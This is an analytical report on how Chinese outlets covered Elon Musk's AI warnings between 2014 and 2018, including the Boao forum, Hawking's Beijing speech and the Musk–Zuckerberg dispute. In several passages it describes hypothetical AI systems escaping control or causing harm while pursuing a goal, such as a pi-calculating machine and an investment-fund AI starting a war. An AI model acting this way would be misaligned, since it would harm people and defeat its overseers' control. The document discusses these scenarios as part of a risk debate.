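# Chinese media coverage of Elon Musk's AI warnings, 2014 to 2018

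## What did Musk first say, and how did the warnings reach Chinese readers?

Elon Musk, who runs the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, began warning in 2014 that artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten humanity. He repeated the warning over the next four years. In July 2017 he argued about it with Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and that September he tweeted that competition over AI might cause a third world war. Chinese news sites, science journals and state media reported some of these statements and debated them. Chinese writers came to call the belief that AI may harm or replace humanity "AI threat theory" (人工智能威胁论), and usually associated it with Musk and the British physicist Stephen Hawking.

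A few terms recur in the Chinese debate. Weak AI does one kind of task, such as recognising speech or playing a board game. Strong AI (强人工智能) would match or exceed human intelligence in general. A superintelligence would far outperform people at nearly every mental task. The singularity (奇点) is the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes uncontrollable.

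### Musk's statements in 2014

In early August 2014 Musk recommended a new book on Twitter, *Superintelligence* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and said AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has no further use.) Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* printed both tweets and explained the book's reasoning. An AI able to improve itself could quickly pass human intelligence, and nothing guarantees that it would share human values. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi, which he thinks is probably easier to build than one whose goal is human welfare. Such a machine could be dangerous without malice or consciousness,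 because it would need matter and energy for its task and people would be an obstacle.

Musk made his better-known statement on 24 October 2014, at a conference for the centenary of the aeronautics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported his answer to a question from the audience. Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. He said he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, to keep people from doing something very foolish. He then made his best-remembered remark, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon." He added that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out.

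Musk's remark about the demon at MIT came with a fairly modest proposal for regulatory oversight. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, whose advisory board Musk had joined some months before, quoted the two together. An editor short of space could easily keep the remark and cut the proposal, leaving readers with a prediction of doom and no sign that Musk had asked for regulation. Musk had also invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build an artificial brain, alongside Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher, as Live Science noted. He told the broadcaster CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

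### How foreign news reached Chinese readers

Chinese readers could find such remarks in several kinds of outlet. Portals, large websites such as Sina, Tencent, NetEase and Sohu, carry news from many sources as well as their own. Technology sites such as Huxiu and 36Kr write for people interested in the industry. State outlets, including Xinhua, China Daily and the broadcaster CGTN, belong to the state or the Communist Party. A foreign story often arrives as a compiled translation (编译), for which an editor picks passages from one or more foreign reports, translates them and combines them under a Chinese headline. Other sites then repost the finished item, so their readers never see what the editor left out. For example, *霍金“人工智能威胁论”是未雨绸缪还是危言耸听?* (2018) is a Huxiu article that the news site Huanqiu republished under its own editor's name, with a credit to Huxiu at the end.

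Searches found no Chinese-language report from 2014 of Musk's MIT answer, so it is not known how the first translators rendered the demon or whether they kept the call for oversight. The call did appear in some later Chinese writing. In March 2018 Huanqiu wrote that Musk had described AI as possibly the greatest threat to human civilisation and had urged governments to regulate it quickly. But that wording may come from his 2017 statements, and it is poor evidence of what readers in Beijing saw in October 2014.

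### The Boao dialogue of March 2015

Among reports by Chinese outlets that are still easy to find, the earliest to cover a Musk warning is in English and concerns one he gave in China. On 29 March 2015, Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, hosted Musk and Microsoft's founder Bill Gates at a breakfast session of the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. *Bill Gates tells China to learn from Japan's mistakes* (Wan, 2015), published in the South China Morning Post, reported that Li had that same month proposed a state-led AI research project called "China Brain" and suggested that the army help with it.

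According to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), Musk compared AI to nuclear research, where "releasing the energy is easy" but containing it safely is very difficult. He concluded that "vastly more effort" should go into AI safety than into advancing AI. He said the outcome might be good or bad, and could be catastrophic if AI had its equivalent of a nuclear meltdown.

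China Daily published its version, *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015), the same evening. It replaces nuclear research with "the arms" and omits the meltdown. It keeps Musk's point that releasing energy is easy and controlling it is hard, but reduces his demand that safety work far outweigh work on capability to "we should promote the safety of artificial intelligence", which hardly anyone in the industry would oppose. The stiff English suggests that the quotations were translated back from a Chinese interpreter's version, though Liu doesn't explain how they were produced. Liu also quotes Musk as saying that he does not oppose AI, that the direction is right, and that "we cannot rush". Nothing in the published English excerpts matches those words, but because they are only excerpts, he may well have said something similar.

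Liu's report handled Gates's remarks worse. 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) quotes Gates on how quickly machines could overtake people. He argued that evolution has given humans a general-purpose learning algorithm, but that it runs on the brain, a very slow computer with little memory that can pass data to other brains only by talking. Once engineers put that algorithm into silicon, machines would reach a superhuman level almost at once, with the whole internet to read. Liu turned this into a muddled sentence about mathematical models of human evolution "implanted into knowledge", and credited it to Musk. Chinese readers therefore got a description of how engineers hope to build AI instead of an argument for why there might be little warning. The report did tell them that Gates agreed with Musk, and it named Bostrom's book, which curious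 readers could look up.

Neither China Daily's account nor the English excerpts mention regulation. Musk may not have raised it at Boao, so its absence doesn't show that the newspaper left it out.

### An essay on WeChat and an answer to it

Musk's own words were only one of the channels through which the warnings reached Chinese readers. In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban published a long essay, "The AI Revolution: The Road to Superintelligence". What is known here of its reception in China comes from a critic, William Wang (王威廉), then a doctoral student in AI at Carnegie Mellon University. He attacked the essay in a June 2015 column, *奇点理论* (王, 2015), asking in the title whether singularity theory is science or junk science. Wang wrote that a Chinese translation appeared in February and spread widely on the messaging app WeChat under a new title, roughly "AI Reaches the Singularity: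 The Strongest Argument, in Three Parts". The new title presented AI as having already arrived, whereas Urban's had described a road to superintelligence. According to Wang, readers who finished the essay were asking whether humans could now do nothing but wait to die.

Most of the column concerns Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) put the singularity in 2045. Wang compared Kurzweil's idea with the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of a scientific theory, which is an explanation of some part of nature that draws together facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses. Wang argued that the singularity theory had no strict mathematical statement or proof, proposed no actual technique, and offered no testable measure or repeatable experiment based on data. Wang added that the theory had produced no technology of value in the ten years after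 the book appeared, and that mainstream AI researchers had never accepted it.

Wang then criticized Kurzweil himself. He searched the paper archive of the main international AI association and found nothing by Kurzweil. He disputed Kurzweil's claims to have invented speech recognition and speech synthesis, tracing both to Bell Labs, and pointed out that Kurzweil sold longevity pills to people who hoped to live until 2045. He also borrowed an American critic's list of the ways Kurzweil sold junk science, which included playing on fear and quoting celebrities in place of scientific argument.

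To the question of whether people should worry about their safety, Wang's answer was that there was "no need at all" (完全没必要担心). His evidence was the state of the technology in 2015:

- Speech recognisers made very many errors with old people, children and speakers with heavy regional accents.
- Translation between Spanish and English had made some progress, but from Chinese or Arabic into English it was still weak. A photograph in the column shows a sign whose English text reads, in effect, "translation server error".
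- Deep learning, the method behind most of the recent gains, had brought no breakthrough in reasoning, logic, planning or robotics.

He also quoted a Carnegie Mellon colleague, Eduard Hovy, who asked what the word "bought" means to a computer in the sentence "Xiao Ming bought a car". He ended with a joke from another colleague, Justine Cassell, that nobody need fear the robots because their batteries will be flat in twenty minutes.

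Wang never mentions Musk, and the column is not a reply to him. Its case against Kurzweil's date is strong but would not answer Musk, who gave no date at MIT. Wang cited failing products in asking whether robots could outdo humans within ten years, but a person might agree that they could not and still want oversight in place before they could. This argument also weakens as products improve, and machines have since overcome most of the failures Wang listed. The column does tell readers that AI researchers were already studying the social effects of their work, which the WeChat title hid. Wang's example was a hundred-year study that Eric Horvitz, a former president of the AI association, had launched at Stanford.

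### Loss of control in a science journal

Some Chinese academics took the danger more seriously. On 17 April 2015, the newspaper *Wenhui Bao* (文汇报) ran a feature on whether AI was humanity's "Terminator". Later that year, the journal *Science and Technology Review* (科技导报) reprinted it in a special issue for the 2015 World Robot Conference, with the calmer title "Will intelligent robots surpass humans?" (*智能机器人会超越人类吗*, Liu Liyuan, 2015). Liu gave the most space to Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原), a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who returned to the subject in a 2017 debate.

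Jiang based his argument on how quickly strong AI might become superintelligence. Getting from weak to strong AI might take decades, but some forecasters expected the next step to take only two years, and the longest estimate was thirty. If people were going to lose control, they would begin to lose it at the strong stage and have none left once AI became superintelligent. Jiang rejected the common objection that a made thing cannot surpass its maker, replying that no theorem proves this and that children are often cleverer than their parents. He called AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things humans were doing.

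Jiang's best illustration was a board-game program on his own computer, which kept learning from experts' games online until he seldom won. Then he found an old Ming dynasty opening that wasn't in any online database, and went from winning under 20 per cent of games to winning 70 per cent. A programmer could fix this weakness with a rule telling the program to learn from any opponent who keeps beating it. A program that wrote such a rule for itself would frighten Jiang. He admitted that there was hardly any evidence of this, but added that people might not notice when it happened.

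Liu Liyuan also cited two other sceptics. Li Jie, who directed a centre for intelligent maintenance at the University of Cincinnati, said that software can learn only within the limits its programmers set and can never have inspiration. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student at Jiang's university with a background in computing, said that human decisions combine knowledge with feeling and will, and that simulating a brain was still very far off. But Chen also worried that nobody knows what machines will learn from the vast and contradictory body of human knowledge, or what values they will form from it.

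The feature sorts fears of AI into misuse and technical faults, a dependence so deep that life loses its meaning, and an AI that turns bad and harms people "driven by consciousness". Bostrom's pi machine fits none of these well, because it works as designed and needs no consciousness. Much of the feature's reassurance depends on how hard consciousness and emotion are to reproduce, which does not answer the argument behind Musk's tweets. The feature does not name Musk, but it cites Hawking's fear that an AI could redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held humans back.

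### Hawking in Beijing

Two years later, on 27 April 2017, Hawking himself addressed a Chinese audience in a video speech that opened the Global Mobile Internet Conference (GMIC) in Beijing. The science site Zhishifenzi ("The Intellectual") reposted the full text in English and Chinese from a WeChat account. In 知识分子's *霍金最新演讲:让人工智能造福人类及其赖以生存的家园* (2017), Hawking says that powerful AI will be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knows which. He also mentions his connection to Musk. Both had signed an open letter in January 2015 asking for research on AI's effects on society, and both sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, which drafted it. Hawking described the letter as "informative, but not alarmist".

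The English and Chinese texts appear side by side, so readers can see where the translation changed the meaning. Hawking suggested that "perhaps we should all stop for a moment" and direct research "not only" at making AI more capable but also at its benefit to society. The Chinese version is more drastic, saying that scientific research itself should pause and shift its emphasis from capability to social benefit. Other changes made the text milder. Hawking evidently asked whether "dystopic outcomes" were possible, but the English transcript has "days topic outcomes", and the Chinese translates this error as a question about whether "such a topic nowadays" could become reality. Hawking also reported Musk's view that incautious use of superhuman AI "will" harm the human race, but the Chinese has "may".

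The organisers then put eight questions to Hawking from Chinese entrepreneurs, scientists and internet users, none of which asked how a superintelligence might escape control. The venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee came nearest, remarking that restraining humans is harder than restraining AI and asking how to rein in the large internet companies that profit from their users' data. Fu Sheng of the software company Cheetah Mobile asked whether the soul might be a quantum form. Baidu's president Zhang Yaqin asked what would follow data-driven computing, and the Stanford physicist Zhang Shoucheng asked what Hawking would write to aliens on the back of an envelope. Both Zhangs had sat on an AI panel at Boao a month earlier. The official summary by the Boao Forum for Asia (博鳌亚洲论坛, 2017) lists among the panel's main points that AI replacing humans exists only in science-fiction films. Hawking raised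 the subject of control himself when the social network Weibo asked what would drive the next great change. But when the musician and investor Hu Haiquan asked which disasters of humanity's own making could end it, Hawking named overpopulation, disease, war, famine, climate change and lack of water, but not AI.

The state broadcaster CGTN raised extinction in the headline of *Will AI really lead to human extinction, as Hawking suggested at GMIC?* (2017), but the article also reported that AI might turn out to be the best thing to happen to humanity. It included Kai-Fu Lee's response that destruction was possible one day but far off at the current level of technology. The article did not mention Musk, although Hawking had named him in the speech.

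The label "AI threat theory" had no settled meaning yet. In July 2017 *Science and Technology Review* printed an item on a newspaper column by Lee, *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (2017), which uses "threat theory" (威胁论) for the older claim that AI will take people's jobs. It is unclear who coined the full phrase. In March 2018, days after Hawking's death, Huanqiu attributed the theory to Hawking in a headline and asked whether it was foresight or scaremongering. Most of the article is about productivity, employment and incomes. Its two sentences on Musk, in a passage on regulation and ethics, mainly cover his request that governments step in, and the writer calls his view "somewhat" similar to Hawking's.

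## How did Chinese outlets report Musk's dispute with Zuckerberg in July 2017?

### What the two men argued

On 15 July 2017 Musk spoke to the US National Governors Association. China Daily's *Should we worry about AI?* (2017), an article by Xinhua, quotes him as calling AI a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". He told the governors that robots would become better than people at everything, and that he had seen the most advanced AI and thought people should be really concerned. He wanted early regulation because he feared that safeguards might otherwise come too late, according to AFP's *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017). ITPro's *Musk slams Zuckerberg for his "limited" understanding of AI* (2017) reports that he also worried that companies were racing to beat their competitors without thinking enough about the consequences.

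Musk also described to the governors how an innocent instruction could lead to disaster. *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017) quotes a similar story that Musk had told in a Werner Herzog documentary. In it, an investment fund tells its AI to do nothing except maximise the value of its portfolio. The AI might decide that the best way is to bet against consumer companies, buy shares in arms makers and start a war, in which case it would do harm without malfunctioning, like Bostrom's pi machine.

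Zuckerberg responded on Sunday 23 July, in a live video he made while barbecuing in his garden. The Next Web's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk says Zuckerberg's understanding of AI is 'limited'* (2017) recounts that a viewer had brought up an interview in which Musk named AI as his largest fear. Zuckerberg said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* gives the fullest account of his reasons. He said AI would drive cars more safely than people do and was already helping doctors diagnose illness and choose drugs. He granted that people can use any technology for good or bad and should be careful what they build. But he found calls to slow AI down "really questionable", because anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis.

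Musk replied on Twitter on 25 July: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." That evening Zuckerberg published a post about how AI could benefit healthcare and transport. He mentioned a Facebook paper that had won an award at a computer vision conference. Vanian noted that the post did not mention Musk.

Musk and Zuckerberg barely addressed each other's points, and Musk's tweet contained no argument. Zuckerberg's examples are a good answer to someone who wants to stop AI, but Musk had asked for regulation, and governments regulate cars and medicines without opposing them.

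### Xinhua's account

Xinhua's reporter began with a "war between tech titans", between people worried about AI and "calling for slowing down the process of building it" and the optimists. Zuckerberg had used almost exactly those words about slowing down to describe his opponents, but nothing the reporter quotes from Musk asks for a slowdown. The reporter correctly writes that Musk urged "proactive regulation", but only after introducing his position in Zuckerberg's terms.

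China Daily also quotes Zuckerberg at greater length, with about 140 words to Musk's 70. More than half of those 140 words are a passage on how basic research improves medicine, cars, news feeds and search results all at once, which follows some praise for researchers at Facebook, Cornell and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The passage appears to come from the post of Tuesday evening, but China Daily prints it before Musk's tweet of the same day, so Musk seems to dismiss an argument that Zuckerberg had not yet published.

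Among the experts, Andrew Ng, a former chief scientist at Baidu, took the clearest side. On the day of Musk's tweet, he congratulated Zuckerberg on "speaking out against AI fear mongering". Ng had built many AI products and saw no clear path for AI to surpass human intelligence. He thought job losses were a huge problem and wished people would focus on them instead of being distracted by science fiction.

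To support Musk's side, the reporter quoted one sentence each from Hawking and Gates. Hawking said that full AI could end the human race, and Gates said that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". Neither quotation includes a reason, although both men had explained their concerns to Chinese audiences, Hawking in Beijing only three months earlier and Gates at Boao. The reporter also introduced Hawking, a physicist, as another worried "tech billionaire".

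Xinhua had interviewed three more people itself:

- Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, said that AI could make life better, and that everyone from professors to lawmakers should be at the table to discuss its use.
- Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, whose program Libratus had beaten leading poker professionals in January, called the risks "way over-hyped". He had said so earlier in the year, so he was not answering Musk's speech.
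- Matt Kodama, a vice president at the company Recorded Future, thought that the people using the tools mattered most.

The article also quotes Kodama as saying that technology "can generally always be used for good and bad". Zuckerberg had said the same thing in his video four days earlier. Kodama may have been quoting him, or the reporter may have mixed up two sets of notes. Other phrases match Clifford's *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, an American report that the South China Morning Post carried in Hong Kong. Both articles describe Zuckerberg "smoking meats" in his backyard, and both refer to alarm bells over AI as a threat to "our safety and well-being". Clifford's headline names Musk as the target of Zuckerberg's criticism, which goes further than what Zuckerberg said.

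Xinhua's reporter never answers the question in the title. The article's own list of "pressing problems" includes only racism, sexism and the loss of millions of jobs, not people losing control of AI. Li's call for lawmakers to join the discussion is close to what Musk had asked of the governors, but the reporter doesn't connect the two. The article ends with Li saying that the ultimate power is love, which in Chinese (爱, *ài*) sounds like "AI".

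### CGTN's version of an American story

CGTN's *Musk vs Zuckerberg*, from the same few days, is largely an American article by the Associated Press (AP). The original is still available as CBS News' *Should You Be Worried About The Rise Of AI?* CGTN's editors shortened it, reworded parts and added a section on China, crediting Reuters and AP at the end. Editors make compiled translations in much the same way, but this text stayed in English. AP wrongly dated Zuckerberg's video to Saturday, and CGTN repeated the mistake, giving the date as 22 July.

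AP's reporter began by saying readers could be forgiven for not finding the question pressing. CGTN's editors replaced this with an opening that asked whether robots will "take control of the world", which they called probably the most daunting question about AI. This opening was more alarming, but most of their other changes weakened Musk's case. AP had described his fear as one of "deliberate (or inadvertent) extinction". CGTN shortened this to "extinction", which removed the only hint that a machine might destroy people unintentionally.

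CGTN also made a longer cut to the AP story, which removed the reasoning behind the fear. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that within a decade AI was "pretty likely" to understand language as well as a college student. It could then read everything that people have ever written. AP then explained that some futurists think such machines could keep learning at an exponential rate and bring about the singularity. CGTN kept Russell's comments but moved them under the heading "Short-term concerns" and dropped the explanation that followed. Its readers were then told that nobody knows whether the singularity is science fiction, without being told what the word meant.

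CGTN's editors gave neither man much space. They kept two short phrases from Zuckerberg and left out his reasons. They included Musk's tweet and his warning that people will be "extremely afraid" once they understand. The report makes his request for regulation look weak. AP had written that he "didn't offer many specifics", and CGTN changed "many" to "any". Both versions report that a Republican governor questioned the value of regulation and that Musk "retreated", saying he mostly wanted government to have more "insight" into the technology. "Retreated" was the AP reporter's judgement. Musk may not have been giving up anything, since a government that means to regulate something it barely understands has good reason to study it first.

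The article is meant to explain what readers "should and shouldn't be worried about", and the answer comes from Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon. He said that with so many immediate problems, worrying about superintelligent computers "would be a tragic waste of time", because current machines could not think in ways their programmers had not provided for. CGTN presented AP's paraphrase of this reason as a direct quotation from Moore. Nobody in the article points out that Moore was describing the machines of 2017, while Musk's complaint was that governments would wait until the machines were much better.

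American reporters, like Chinese state media, leaned toward Zuckerberg's side. Vanian wrote that many AI experts shared Zuckerberg's beliefs, and quoted Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, who complained that efforts to educate Musk about real and imaginary dangers had apparently failed.

### The State Council's plan

AP's story ended with Moore, but CGTN's went on to discuss China's plans for AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, had published a national AI plan the week before that aimed to build a world-leading industry by 2030. The plan set targets for the core AI industries of more than 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion) by 2020 and 400 billion yuan (about $59 billion) by 2025. It also addressed shortages in China, including those of high-end chips, software and trained people. CGTN cited Reuters as saying that China wanted to rival American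 companies such as Google and Microsoft.

The rest of the added section is business news. Robin Li, who had hosted Musk at Boao, said at a Baidu event earlier in July that the golden age of the internet industry was ending and that Baidu was becoming an AI company. He announced large investments in several AI projects, and Baidu introduced its self-driving platform, Apollo, with a live broadcast of Li riding in one of the cars. Tencent was offering 25 AI projects six months of training and other support. The online retailer Alibaba had opened an experimental shop with facial recognition and no staff.

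CGTN linked this section to the rest of its article only by remarking that the world is "passionate about developing AI", and did not use it to answer Musk. It could have connected the two, because the section describes companies and a government trying to overtake their rivals, and such competition was one of Musk's reasons for wanting regulation. But CGTN had not mentioned that reason. It ended the article by reporting that Beijing would play a bigger part through "policy support and regulation", without specifying whether the regulation would address safety.

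The timing is weak evidence that the broadcaster was told to present the plan as China's reply. The plan was recent news, and a Chinese outlet adapting an American technology story has an obvious reason to add something about China. Xinhua's article, published at most eight days after the announcement, does not mention the plan.

### Reports and comment in Chinese

Searches for Chinese reports from the days of the exchange, on portals and on technology sites such as 36Kr and Huxiu, found none, although some almost certainly existed. The July issue of *Science and Technology Review* covered Musk's speech to the governors but did not mention Zuckerberg. It presented his request for regulation as more urgent than American reports did, saying that he called for "swift and resolute" (迅速而坚决) government intervention and oversight. It also placed him, with Hawking, firmly among the opponents of AI's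 development, although he had helped to found a research company to develop AI that would benefit people.

The journal printed this under a subheading that used the full label "AI threat theory", and followed it with quotations from experts who thought the danger exaggerated. All of them had spoken before the speech on 15 July, though readers could easily have taken their remarks for replies to it. John Cioffi, an American engineer known for his work on broadband, had told a Chinese internet conference a few days before the speech that nobody yet needed to worry about the theory. Another quotation dated from 2016.

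The only Chinese-language article found from that time that mentions the dispute comes from Sinovation Ventures (创新工场), Kai-Fu Lee's investment firm. It is undated, but its writer says the exchange happened "a few days ago" and drew in quite a few Chinese and American internet leaders, of whom the writer names only Lee. The writer calls Musk by his Chinese nickname, "Iron Man" (钢铁侠).

The writer brings up the quarrel to introduce a story about two experimental Facebook chatbots that had supposedly invented their own language. Facebook had closed the project, and its researchers explained that the bots had not got out of control. The bots still used English words, but their training did not reward correct grammar, so they had begun to combine the words in a new way. The writer sums this up by saying that their English wasn't very good. The bots were a harmless example of what Musk had described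 to the governors, a program that pursues the goal it was given and ignores what its makers forgot to include.

Lee said that talk of superintelligence and the extermination of humanity has "no real engineering basis at all" (根本没有切实的工程基础), citing his 37 years of research, development and investment in AI. He added that too much worry could make the public miss AI's opportunities and neglect its more urgent problems. Sinovation introduces the first of these remarks as something Lee had said earlier, so he may not have been responding to Musk and Zuckerberg. He also had money at stake, since the essay by Lee that follows recommends practical robots and mentions one maker, Dorabot, as a company Sinovation had funded.

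Lee referred to the two men directly in another Chinese article that year, *李开复:发钱解决AI失业潮?* ("Kai-Fu Lee: Can Handing Out Money Solve the Wave of AI Unemployment?"). He observed that Musk and Zuckerberg often clash over AI but agree on a universal basic income, a fixed payment from the government to every citizen regardless of need or employment. In a speech at Harvard in May, Zuckerberg had recommended that the government consider one, and Musk thought it the best solution. Lee called it a good start, but far from enough to give people who lost their jobs a secure future.

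## How did Chinese researchers and executives answer the warnings?

Most of the Chinese researchers and executives who played down the danger were discussing the singularity or AI threat theory in general, and few were replying to Musk. Zhu Yehua (祝叶华), who reported Musk's speech to the governors in the July 2017 issue of *Science and Technology Review*, described opinion on AI as polarized, with Musk and Hawking on one side. As evidence that Hawking thought AI would threaten humanity, Zhu cited a 2016 newspaper article in which Hawking expressed a worry about jobs, that automation would spread unemployment to the middle classes.

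Three Chinese researchers made most of the arguments against the warnings. Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University gave his opinion in 2016. Wang Feiyue and Yi Jianqiang, both of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, spoke to *People's Daily* on 10 July 2017, five days before Musk's speech. They argued that AI was still weak, that it was a tool, and that jobs would change rather than vanish. Other researchers and executives made similar points until the end of 2018.

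### AI was still weak

Deng spoke to Zhu soon after AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In Zhu's *“弱人工智能+”时代来了* ("The era of 'weak AI plus' has arrived", 2016), Deng divided AI into three levels. Perceptual intelligence, such as recognising objects and speech, had come close to human performance by learning from huge amounts of data. Researchers were still struggling with cognitive intelligence and had not even begun work on creative intelligence, which would need insight and inspiration. AlphaGo owed its victory to data from tens of millions of games, so Deng saw no reason to exaggerate its importance. He thought strong AI was a long way off and people had no need to fear it.

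When Zhu reused the interview in 2017, he kept Deng's forecast but left out the reason for it, which was that there had been no fundamental breakthrough at the higher, cognitive level. Deng was discussing the singularity and mentioned neither Musk nor Hawking. He spent much of the interview arguing for government support of the industry, including driverless cars, which he had worked on since 2009.

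Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, made the argument in more detail at a public lecture on 8 July 2017. *Wenhui Bao* (文汇报, 2017) printed his list of failed forecasts. Alan Turing had expected a program to pass his test of conversation by 2000. Researchers in the 1960s had promised robot secretaries, machine psychotherapists and a program that could beat a chess champion, but only the chess program had appeared, some thirty years late. Japan's 1980s plan for a computer that people could talk to had collapsed.

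Wei also gave examples of how shallow the successes were. A program had just scored 105 on the mathematics paper of the national university entrance exam, losing marks because many questions were in words. He thought a computer would be unable to solve an old schoolbook puzzle that asks how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a cage with 10 heads and 30 legs. A neural network trained on the sides of right-angled triangles would learn to predict the missing side but would never arrive at Pythagoras' theorem. An image search could find photographs of Shanghai's Oriental Pearl Tower but fail on a simple sketch of it.

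Deng and Wei were right about the AI of their day, and their argument would have been a good answer to anyone who thought in 2017 that machines were about to take over. But like William Wang's 2015 column, it didn't refute Musk's case for early regulation, because the weakness of present AI gives governments more time to prepare without showing that preparation is unnecessary.

Experts had also been too pessimistic about AI's progress, so the failed forecasts don't settle the matter either. Lei Jun, who founded the phone maker Xiaomi, had played Go as a computing student. He told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in September 2018 that people had once thought no machine would beat the best Go players within a hundred years. His speech is in CDA数据分析师's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享* (2018), a collection of talks from the conference.

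That autumn, Tan, deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, discussed fears about AI in a lecture to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (Tan, 2018, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*). He said that general AI was only at its starting stage, and that AI had "IQ" but no "EQ", or emotional intelligence. He called it a misconception that robots would rule the world and enslave people within 30 years, and feared that such ideas would hold back AI's development. Tan also described a "devil camp" who thought AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Musk had made a similar claim in a 2014 tweet, but Tan named nobody in the camp. Elsewhere in the lecture, he mentioned Musk's interest in putting chips in human brains.

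Some researchers were mainly annoyed with the press. Late in 2017 a computer-vision professor in Los Angeles complained that Chinese media kept featuring a physicist who had never studied AI predicting the end of humanity. He had also heard two radio presenters describe Facebook's chatbots as a superintelligence that was upgrading itself within seconds until the programmers shut it down. His complaint about the radio programme was fair, but a physicist's lack of training in AI is only a reason to check his argument and does not refute it.

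The forecasts of slow progress now look wrong. In June 2017 Kai-Fu Lee wrote in the New York Times that machines might not control people "for hundreds of years, if ever". He saw "no known path" from the best programs to general AI, and thought AI poorly suited to creativity, planning and work that crosses fields. Nine years later, Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) reported his advice on that question. Lee expects AI to have the advantage over people in every field that involves data, leaving them the work that depends on intuition and emotional connection. This doesn't prove Musk right about losing control, but it gives Lee's readers much less reason to be reassured by his 2017 timeline.

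### AI is a tool

Wang Feiyue told *People's Daily* that AI was a new kind of tool, created by human wisdom, that people needed to handle complex problems and predict the unknown. He said that in workplaces that actually used AI, people had kept their jobs but changed roles. They still had to monitor the AI's performance, analyse information and control the process.

Wang was describing workplaces "at the present stage" (现阶段), where supervision worked. Musk feared that supervision would stop working once machines became much more capable than their supervisors, and calling AI a tool does not show that it would continue to work. Lee, in *The Real Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, also called AI products "only tools, not a competing form of intelligence". He defined AI as technology that takes in large amounts of information from one field and uses it to make decisions "in the service of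 a specified goal", such as maximising a lender's profits. In Herzog's documentary, Musk told a story about an investment fund's AI that had much the same goal and started a war to achieve it. Lee treated the goal as a sign that people were in charge, whereas Musk worried about what the person who set it had forgotten to rule out.

At the Shanghai conference, Jack Ma, then chairman of the online retailer Alibaba, accepted that machines would be cleverer than people, just as cars are faster. He said that people should learn to respect machine intelligence, which must have its own way of thinking. But he was sure that machines would never have wisdom, because they could not have values, dreams or love. He put this as a pun, saying that machines have only chips (芯) while people have hearts (心). Both words are pronounced *xīn*. He said people should worry instead that their own wisdom might stop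 growing.

Ma meant this to reassure his audience, but it comes close to describing Bostrom's pi machine. If he was right that machines will become more intelligent than people but never acquire values, somebody has to make sure they do no harm.

Others answered that machines were not conscious. After Wei's lecture, Yu Hai, a sociologist at Fudan, was asked about the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had said in Beijing two days earlier that inorganic beings would replace organic ones. Yu replied that this made sense only if the machines were conscious, and Harari himself had said that they were not. At a science panel in Beijing early in 2018, two speakers likewise saw no sign that AI could produce a will of its own, and one called some of the public's worries groundless (杞人忧天, an idiom about a man who feared that the sky would fall). A third speaker countered that if AI came to run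 the financial system, cars and homes from one centre, the damage it could do might have nothing to do with whether it was conscious. He had the better argument, since a trading program can ruin people without being conscious.

### The real danger is to jobs

Lee also thought AI was dangerous, but for a different reason, which he explained in a New York Times essay. He predicted that AI would spread from lending to thousands of other fields and replace bank tellers, telemarketers, drivers and even radiologists. The Industrial Revolution had replaced some jobs with others, but AI would eliminate them while the companies that owned it made enormous profits. Governments would have to tax those companies heavily and pay people who agreed to retrain or to do "service jobs of love", such as going with an elderly person to the doctor.

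Lee thought only the United States and China could afford this. He argued that a company with more data makes a better product, which brings in more data and more talent, and that the two countries were already far ahead. Other countries, in his view, would have to let American or Chinese companies profit from their citizens in return for welfare payments, which would make them economic dependents. Lee acknowledged that his own firm had invested in an automated loan company of the kind he described.

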